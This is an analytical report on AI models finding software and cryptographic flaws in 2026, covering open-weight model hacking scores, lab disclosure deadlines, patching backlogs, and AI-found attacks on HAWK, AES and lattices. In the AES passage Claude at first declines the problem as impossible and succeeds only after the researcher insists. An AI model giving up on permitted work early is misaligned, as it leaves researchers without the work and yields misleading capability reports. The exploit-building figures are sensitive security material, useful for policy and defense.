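Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Fable 5's score. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released the weights to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their most capable models for security work. Two weeks may be long enough to test a model's safeguards,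 but maintainers could not have fixed many flaws in that time.

Moonshot took the other approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

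Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to build an attack that can run any code the attacker chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

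| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and Maier rightly calls the result more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. The removal also did little to limit what attackers could download, since a rival open-weight model scored higher.

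Moonshot had a narrower aim, to avoid releasing an open model that could do more than the best closed ones. According to Moonshot, closed models released three or more months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro. The company also argues that open models help people who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. Its experiment is still useful to other developers because it compares the same model with and without the material. The result suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at everything else.

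### How the labs disclose flaws

A lab that restricts access to a model must still decide what to do with the flaws it finds using that model. OpenAI announced its disclosure policy in June 2025, expecting more powerful AI to make coordinated disclosure necessary (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). The September version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), requires a security engineer to check every flaw found by an automated system before the company reports it. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw or if the maintainer does not respond or act diligently.

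Google's Big Sleep project, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and Project Zero, uses AI to look for software flaws. In July 2025, Big Sleep joined Project Zero's trial of early public notices and followed the same disclosure deadlines as Project Zero (Willis).

In January 2027, Anthropic will replace its 90-day deadline with deadlines of 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that the company has seen rediscovery become more common as models improve.

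Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is 7 days, which can be extended by another 7. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

A human researcher normally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. The company suggests a fix when it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its results directly to maintainers who sign up for it.

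Once a fix for a flaw is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Project Zero no longer waits, because AI can quickly work out a flaw from its fix.

The available evidence favors Project Zero's view, at least for open-source software, where attackers can read the fix as soon as developers add it to the code. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. In Moonshot's test, the released Kimi model built attacks for 81% of the recently disclosed flaws it was given. Both results come from test conditions, so they don't measure how often criminals use the models this way. Waiting may still slow attackers who lack such a model, but users can no longer count on having 30 days to update.

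### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Anthropic searches open-source software for flaws with its own models, separately from its partners' work. By May 2026 it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. The table shows later figures from Anthropic's public dashboard.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed them | 6,376 |
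| The firms confirmed that they were real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported them to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the reports | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released fixes | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms are not the main problem, though the firms review the most serious findings first and the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic reports that the team at Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. But according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Cloudflare also warned that people still had to weed out many false alarms, especially in programs written in the older languages C and C++.

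The model is less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May covers 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and people then checked. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model estimated. A maintainer who relied on its ratings would therefore spend time on many less urgent problems.

Human work limits the rest of the process. By November, the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this process, so more than 4,000 confirmed findings had apparently not reached them, although some duplicated flaws that other people had already reported. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

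By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in June, when Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. But the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, as maintainers received six or seven new reports for each new fix. At that rate of fixing, they would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already had.

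The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. In May, Anthropic also pointed out that most of its reports were recent. That explanation was weaker by November, when every report sent before August had passed the 90-day deadline.

According to Anthropic's May update, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, which is within the new 30-day deadline. But this average covers only the flaws that maintainers had fixed, and a volunteer who receives twenty reports at once can't fix them all in two weeks. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers using Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

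Anthropic did not keep to its own 90-day deadline for publishing findings either. It keeps a public record of its findings as dated fingerprints. In June, VulnCheck, a security company, used this record to show that 10 findings had passed the deadline unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its reports on serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

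A deadline puts pressure on a company that could assign more people to security, but a volunteer may have nobody else to ask. Publishing overdue reports could therefore expose the users of volunteer-run projects that never had the staff to respond. But if Anthropic keeps postponing publication, maintainers will learn to ignore its deadlines. Project Zero has rarely faced this choice, because vendors fixed nearly all the flaws it reported before the deadline.

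More help for maintainers would address the cause. On 25 June, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for organizations that help maintainers patch flaws and automate some of the work. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can write more fixes, but maintainers are still responsible for accepting them and have to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else.

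### Did restricting the models help defenders?

The strongest evidence for the restriction comes from organizations that repaired their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. After about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic has not published how many the partners fixed, so the number of discoveries is a poor measure of how much safer users became.

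Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and pose as a bank. It was in the library's code, not in an algorithm, so wolfSSL's developers could patch it.

The restriction did not last long. GLM-5.3's weights became available in late August, less than five months after the launch of Project Glasswing, consistent with the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured. People could use GLM-5.3 to find flaws and build attacks without supervision, though its score on one test doesn't prove that it matches Mythos Preview in every respect.

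Defenders and attackers also had other tools from the start. In January 2026, three months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenSSL released fixes for 12 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. OpenSSL is one of the most closely studied cryptographic libraries. In June, AISLE claimed that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests, and Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

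Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the argument over restricting Mythos no longer mattered. In Uren's reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand believed it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. This is a good reason not to rely on restriction for long, but Anthropic had presented it as temporary from the beginning. Even a few months are useful to a company that can fix a serious flaw in two weeks, though much less so to an open-source project with a years-long backlog.

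The restriction also gave some companies an advantage over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI labs now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, so early access helped them compete as well as protect their customers.

Starting with large companies was still reasonable, because a fix to Windows or a major browser protects billions of people who could never have joined the program. It did less for small organizations that write their own software. The October tiers partly address this objection by admitting individuals and open-source maintainers, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body with members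 from government and industry might eventually run such projects. Such a body would reduce the labs' power over their customers' competitors, but it would need enough technical staff to judge applications within days.

Restricting access to a model protects people only if they can use the extra months to make repairs. Many software flaws can be fixed in that time, but Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in algorithms, and replacing a widely used algorithm takes years.

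## AI results with consequences for cryptography that were published in 2026

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published four results relevant to cryptographic algorithms themselves rather than to the software that runs them. None of the four endangers a system in use, so publishing them was less risky than publishing a working attack, but the companies still handled them differently.

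| Result | Published | Effect on systems in use | Who heard first | Length of private notice | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, a proposed signature algorithm | 28 July | None, because HAWK is only a candidate | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | 4 to 8 weeks for the designers | Outside academics, and anyone who runs the code |
| Attack on AES with 7 of its 10 rounds | 28 July | None, because real systems use all the rounds | The US government and industry partners | Not published | Anthropic's researchers and outside academics |
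| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | None known | Nobody, as far as is known | None known | A computer, step by step |
| Four papers on lattices | 30 November | None, because the attack is far too slow | Outside cryptographers and the US government | 14 days | Outside cryptographers, who estimated the attack's cost |

### HAWK

In 2022, NIST asked cryptographers to propose more signature algorithms that resist quantum computers. One proposal, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, it was one of nine remaining candidates and the only one based on lattices.

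Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and two considered the idea that became the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work.

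HAWK's designers provided a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, as a challenge for attackers. Matthew Green notes that Anthropic's code recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours.

Recovering a key is still impractical for the versions of HAWK meant for real use, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's paper lowers the estimated number of operations needed from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. A second estimation method, also from HAWK's specification, gives about 2^81 and 2^147. By either estimate, HAWK-512 now falls short of the usual target of 128 bits of security.

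The designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security level. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so Green thinks NIST is now very unlikely to standardize it.

Full publication was an easy choice because NIST could not have judged HAWK properly if one company had kept the best attack to itself. NIST runs its competitions in public so that people will find flaws before anyone depends on an algorithm. Late in an earlier competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

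The main danger in publishing the method was that it might also work against other algorithms already in use. Anthropic reported that it does not affect other lattice-based cryptography or the other signature candidates. Green agrees that it does not affect Falcon, a related algorithm that NIST is standardizing.

Giving HAWK's designers weeks of private notice did no harm, and Anthropic notified NIST's public mailing list on the day it released the paper. If NIST had already standardized HAWK, the same discovery, which cost $100,000, could have forced a migration lasting years.

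### AES with seven rounds

AES is a cipher that protects data almost everywhere. Cryptographers often attack weakened versions of a cipher to judge the full version's safety margin. Mythos Preview worked on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, and made the best earlier attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

The attack is still impractical, even against the weakened cipher. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. The new method does not reduce this number.

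Green considers the AES result much less interesting than the HAWK result. He calls it a modest improvement on work from 2013, and doubts whether the speedup is entirely real, since nobody can run the attack to measure it. But he considers it genuine progress in technique.

At first, Claude would not work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. The researcher sent messages telling it to look for new ideas and not to settle for easy ones. Three days after the last message, Claude found the main idea. It refined the attack for a few more days, producing about a billion tokens in total. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result and write the paper.

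Anthropic had little reason to withhold this method, because attackers can't use it and specialists can't evaluate it without reading it. The greater risk was that people would hear of an attack on AES and replace a cipher that still works. The company reduced that risk by stating in its announcement that no software in use would have to change.

The same announcement mentioned several other attacks that Anthropic had not finished checking and did not publish in full. One was on LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for small devices. Mythos Preview's attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds ran in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack on the same number of rounds took 2^86 steps. Anthropic also reported improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on other algorithms, including SHA-1. It did not say whether the SHA-1 result applied to the full function, so people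 who still use SHA-1 could not tell what the improvement meant for them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's result of 26 October concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the best still took about 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed number greater than zero.

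The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could avoid a running time in which doubling n doubles the exponent. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly. The New York Times reported the result in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and noted that the larger question of P versus NP, whether a truly fast method exists, remains open.

OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Green warned in July that experts often still have to confirm that the theorem in a machine-checked proof is the one people care about. That was a smaller problem here because the hypothesis was short and well known.

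The hypothesis concerned logic problems, but its refutation soon affected cryptography. By the end of November, researchers had used the refutation to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, which several post-quantum standards rely on. The attacks would run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, so enlarging the lattice adds a little less security than cryptographers had expected. Nobody has reported that the attacks make any real system practical to break.

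OpenAI was right to publish, because a result about such a basic problem matters to all of computer science and there was no obvious group of defenders to warn. Secrecy would probably have failed anyway, because Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. This is good evidence that one leading lab can soon rediscover what another has found, at least when the problem is famous enough for both to try it.

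There was still a case for a short delay. If the refutation had led to a practical attack on encryption, defenders would have learned of it no earlier than attackers. Before publishing a new general-purpose algorithm, a lab could spend a few days working with cryptographers and its own models to check whether any system in use depends on the old limit. They could miss something, but the check would take little effort.

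### The lattice papers

NIST's main post-quantum standards include ML-KEM, for setting up shared keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes the algorithms more efficient. Algorithms built on unstructured lattices are slower but may give attackers less to exploit.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts of its research on structured and unstructured lattices to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Anthropic published four papers two weeks later. One presents a quantum attack on the mathematical problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices.

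Some recipients of the drafts belonged to a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The panel gave its view on the day of publication in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that, against the standards as they are, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical.

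The attack matters in theory because its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially in n, the size of each structured part of the lattice. The group gives the running time as roughly n^(poly(k) log n), where k is the number of parts and poly(k) is a factor that grows with k. If the running time were exponential in n, doubling n would double the number of bits of security. Without the factor poly(k), and with logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2^64 when n is 256 and 2^81 when n is 512, so doubling n increases the exponent by only about a quarter.

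ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use an n of 256, but breaking them would take far more than 2^64 operations because poly(k) multiplies the exponent. The group estimates that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 operations to break, under assumptions that favor the attacker. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. A larger n would help the attack most, but the stronger versions of both standards keep n at 256 and increase k instead.

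Anthropic said it had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real threat, though the findings made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which was more cautious, expects people to improve the attack soon and does not know whether this will make real systems easier to break.

Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarizes an account by Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Drake said that before publication, Anthropic had already lowered its estimate of the operations the attack needed from about 2^10,000 to 2^1,000. Some of that drop may reflect more careful calculation rather than a better attack. NIST intends the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key,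 so the exponent would have to fall by roughly another factor of eight before the attack mattered.

Publishing these papers was a closer decision than publishing the HAWK attack, because organizations are already installing ML-KEM. If someone makes the attack practical, they could use it on traffic recorded today. But keeping the attack secret would not have protected that traffic. Organizations would have chosen ML-KEM without knowing about a reason to combine it with another algorithm, and other researchers could not have looked for improvements to the attack before an attacker found them.

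Two weeks of private review were also useful because specialists had an estimate of the danger ready when the papers came out. They had begun checking Chen's 2024 paper only after it appeared.

### Rumors before publication and relief afterwards

Details of the review leaked, which Drake thought was accidental. Drake said that about 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT, and that Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results. Drake thought there were too many reviewers, and that they should have discussed the work on an encrypted messaging service such as Signal instead of Slack.

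Anthropic first planned to publish on Wednesday, 25 November, according to Drake. It moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to the following Monday. Speculation grew throughout that weekend.

The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes researchers who said they had seen the findings, vague social media posts by AI labs' employees, and alarm among cryptographers. According to Otto, the Guardian reported on Saturday that AI labs had findings that might upend the security of the whole internet.

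Some of the rumors were much more specific than the evidence behind them. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, quotes Scott Aaronson as saying he had heard many rumors that one or both labs had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Someone else warned on social media that anybody would be able to pose as a certificate authority. The lattice papers contained no fast factoring method and no way to impersonate a certificate authority.

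When these results appeared, many people decided they were nothing to worry about. The prediction market Polymarket announced that the internet had declared the breakthrough a "nothingburger". In *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that experts said the attack posed no immediate risk and might never be usable.

Cryptographers took the result more seriously. *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT thinks the result won't threaten today's encryption. Kobeissi's and Kalai's views are compatible, since a discovery can change what researchers believe about an algorithm without making it any less safe to use now. Chris Peikert, a lattice expert at the University of Michigan, pointed out that the attack applied only to a certain kind of structured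 lattice, but called the situation "uncomfortable, largely new territory for cryptography", according to Pearl.

The relief ended within a week, on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said they were withholding details of weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

Once rumors began to spread, Anthropic could have prevented some of the confusion with a brief public notice saying that it would soon publish theoretical papers on lattices and that they had no practical effect on current systems. The notice would have revealed almost nothing beyond what the papers were about to make public. False alarms are harmful because people who have just seen one may ignore the next warning.

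Drake nevertheless thought the review had done more good than harm, and said its organizers wanted to set up a permanent successor, ideally as an independent nonprofit. The group had grown out of an effort by two EPFL researchers, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, to bring together AI labs, NIST and academics. A permanent body could choose its reviewers and agree on secure ways to communicate before the next discovery.

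### The Review Group's advice

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. An organization that stopped because of the lattice papers would keep using older algorithms that a quantum computer could break far more easily. Google estimates that breaking Bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography would take roughly 2^26 of the most demanding quantum operations, compared with more than 2^1000 operations for the new attack on ML-KEM.

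The group recommends that organizations adopting the current standards choose the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two algorithms so that an attacker must break both. If each algorithm had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing in that time would be 1%.

In practice, the failures may be related. The same attack could break two algorithms that use structured lattices, so the group recommends combining algorithms that depend on different mathematics. Even then, an AI model that can break one may also be good at breaking the other. A hybrid takes more computation and sends more data than a single algorithm, but it protects traffic recorded today if one of its two algorithms is later broken.

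Hybrids still need cryptographic agility, because once one algorithm fails, the traffic depends entirely on the other and the owner needs to replace the broken one quickly. The group also wants NIST and other standards bodies to prioritize algorithms of varied designs, even less efficient ones, so that owners have replacements available. NIST has already chosen HQC as a backup to ML-KEM, which relies on different mathematics.

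Finally, the group asks AI labs to report their failures as well as their successes, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had already said that it found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattice systems with quantum computers. The group considers the findings on unstructured lattices meaningful evidence that systems built on them will resist quantum computers.

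The July work shows why the amount of effort matters. Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find in AES, but found an improvement after the researcher insisted. One copy of the model rejected the idea behind the attack that weakened HAWK. A lab that stopped after the first attempt could honestly have reported that both algorithms had resisted attack.

Such reports can also give away secrets. If a lab regularly lists the algorithms that its models failed to break and then leaves out a familiar one, attackers may guess why. A lab can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which algorithms it will report on and publishing on a fixed schedule, but if it broke one of them, it would still have to announce the break, leave a revealing gap or publish something false.

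## The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026

Two days after Anthropic's lattice papers came out, the US government announced that AI companies had found other weaknesses, in cryptography that people already use. Over the next three days, officials and companies confirmed the discoveries but did not name the algorithms.

| Date | Issued by | Assessment of the danger | New information |
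|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | "A significant threat" | AI companies have found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use |
| 2 December | Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | The companies are American |
| 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | None | All eight support a faster migration |
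| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | No immediate threat | The discovery is new and valid |
| 3 December | NIST | None | NIST will soon publish earlier dates for retiring older algorithms |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not an immediate threat to the public | The two labs made the discoveries, which don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards |

### Two assessments on the same day

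On 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reprints part of the notice. The agency called the AI companies' discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat".

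The NSA also published a calmer statement that day with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. The danger also depends on how long the data must stay secret. An attack that becomes usable in 2032 could expose recorded military plans that must stay secret until 2050, but few people will care by then about a shop's card payments from 2026. The agencies did not explain this, so the public had to work out why the same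 agency had issued two different messages.

The calmer statement also did not rule out an attack that somebody could already carry out but few could afford. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic library for the programming language Go, pointed this out within hours in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). British officials and the labs later went further and said there was no immediate threat, although the labs limited this assurance to "the public".

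### What the NSA told operators to do

The NSA published detailed guidance with its notice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it was mainly for national security systems and the contractors who work on them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists the main steps:

- Make an inventory of the public-key algorithms that each system uses.
- Modernize the systems that issue and check certificates.
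- Decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.
- Move connections to TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol that secures websites, with approved settings.

Operators making the inventory were to find and remove any algorithms that the NSA had not approved for these systems. Matishak and Martin note that some of these algorithms are commonly used elsewhere, for example to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

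For systems that can't move to post-quantum algorithms yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of older algorithms as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. It also accepted hybrids for setting up shared keys, which it had previously recommended against. Valsorda took the change as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in, because the most widely available post-quantum option is a hybrid.

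The warning came 30 days before a purchasing rule was due to take effect. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA warned that anyone who bought equipment without them might later have to replace the hardware at great expense.

The detailed guidance was written for national security systems, which most organizations don't run. A bank or hospital had only a general instruction to hurry. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, found the guidance unclear and suggested that organizations prioritize replacing custom cryptographic libraries with those built into operating systems and platforms, and ending their use of TLS 1.0, a version of the protocol from 1999. Shostack expected software that nobody maintains any more to be the hardest part.

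Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguished between organizations more clearly than the American agencies had. In a statement that Otto quotes, he advised those with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up their migration, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

Individuals had little to do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advised people to keep their software up to date, since the new algorithms will arrive in updates. Unique passwords and two-factor authentication would also limit the damage if one website became less secure.

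### Who confirmed the discoveries

The eight technology companies published their statement late on 2 December. They supported the government's guidance and said they were helping organizations follow it, but offered no evidence of their own.

At least one of the eight companies had been told more than it could make public. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." The public does not know how many of the other companies were briefed, or how detailed Cloudflare's briefing was. Google competes with both labs, so it had little reason to support an unfounded claim, but it has also invested in Anthropic. Several of the eight sell cloud services to customers who will need help with the migration.

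Britain's confirmation is better evidence. After a briefing from the NSA, the NCSC told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, not the ones in Anthropic's lattice papers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The center's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose cryptographers could judge such a claim. But GCHQ works closely with the NSA, and Whitehouse did not explain how the center reached its conclusion. A government with no stake in the announcement, or a group of academics, would have been more convincing to people who distrust both agencies.

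### What the labs disclosed on 5 December

On 3 December, the Financial Times linked the discoveries to Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs confirmed this two days later in a joint statement on Anthropic's website.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at the two labs, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months"; the labs withheld the exact dates |
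| What kind of weaknesses are they? | Weaknesses in the mathematics, which have always existed |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld, except that NIST's post-quantum standards do not |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| Did both labs find the same weaknesses? | Not stated |
| Could an attacker forge signatures, read encrypted data, or both? | Not stated |
| How much computation would an attack take? | Not stated |
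| When will the labs publish more? | Not stated |

The weaknesses are as old as the algorithms, so data that somebody recorded ten years ago may be as exposed as data sent today.

That danger applies only if an attack can reveal encrypted data. If it can only forge signatures, recorded traffic is safe, and defenders should start with certificates and software updates. The NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data doesn't settle whether the withheld weaknesses could expose it, because security agencies have long given the same warning about quantum computers.

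The labs also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They had previously expected the move to take several more years, but the new deadline is less than seven months after the announcement.

This decision is some of the strongest public evidence that the labs believe their own warning, because a hurried migration costs money and takes engineers away from other work. It is weaker evidence of how fast others can move, because both labs are young companies with modern software and skilled staff, and neither has to replace thousands of old card terminals or medical devices.

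### Competing explanations

With so little official information, people drew conflicting conclusions about what had happened. On 2 December, Otto linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, a connection the labs later denied. The same day, Matishak and Martin were more cautious. They noticed that the NSA had mentioned several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice-based standards, so the warning might be about something else.

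gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told readers who run industrial systems that quantum computing had already arrived and that this was why the NSA wanted them to hurry. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break the cryptography in use, and the NSA had not claimed otherwise. An operator who believed this article would have taken the right action for the wrong reason.

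Prince's advice changed within days. Tsai records that Prince first told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. According to Shostack, Prince then told them to follow the NSA's guidelines instead. The two recommendations differ in practice because the NSA was recommending RSA with large keys as a stopgap.

Many people treated the first remark as a leak because Prince had received a briefing, but it may have been only cautious advice. RSA and elliptic curves are the main algorithms that post-quantum cryptography will replace, so anyone telling people to migrate could have said the same thing without knowing what the labs had found.

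Valsorda tried to infer the answer from the NSA's guidance. The agency's examples of algorithms to look for included several common elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, but not RSA or larger curves. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also thought the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no new progress in building quantum computers.

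Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, came to a similar conclusion about elliptic curves. The NSA's advice surprised him at first because post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied than the ones they replace, so he expected AI to find more weaknesses in them. On 5 December the labs partly answered this objection by saying that the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses, though the standards could still have others.

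According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him a particular 256-bit curve was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The attack may therefore be impractical even if the source was right.

Neither the labs nor any government has confirmed these guesses. The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it consists of algorithms that were already unapproved for national security systems. The NSA could have published the same list if the labs had found a weakness in only one of those algorithms, or in a different one. The agency left RSA off the list but never said that RSA was safe, so the omission is not a reason to treat it as safe.

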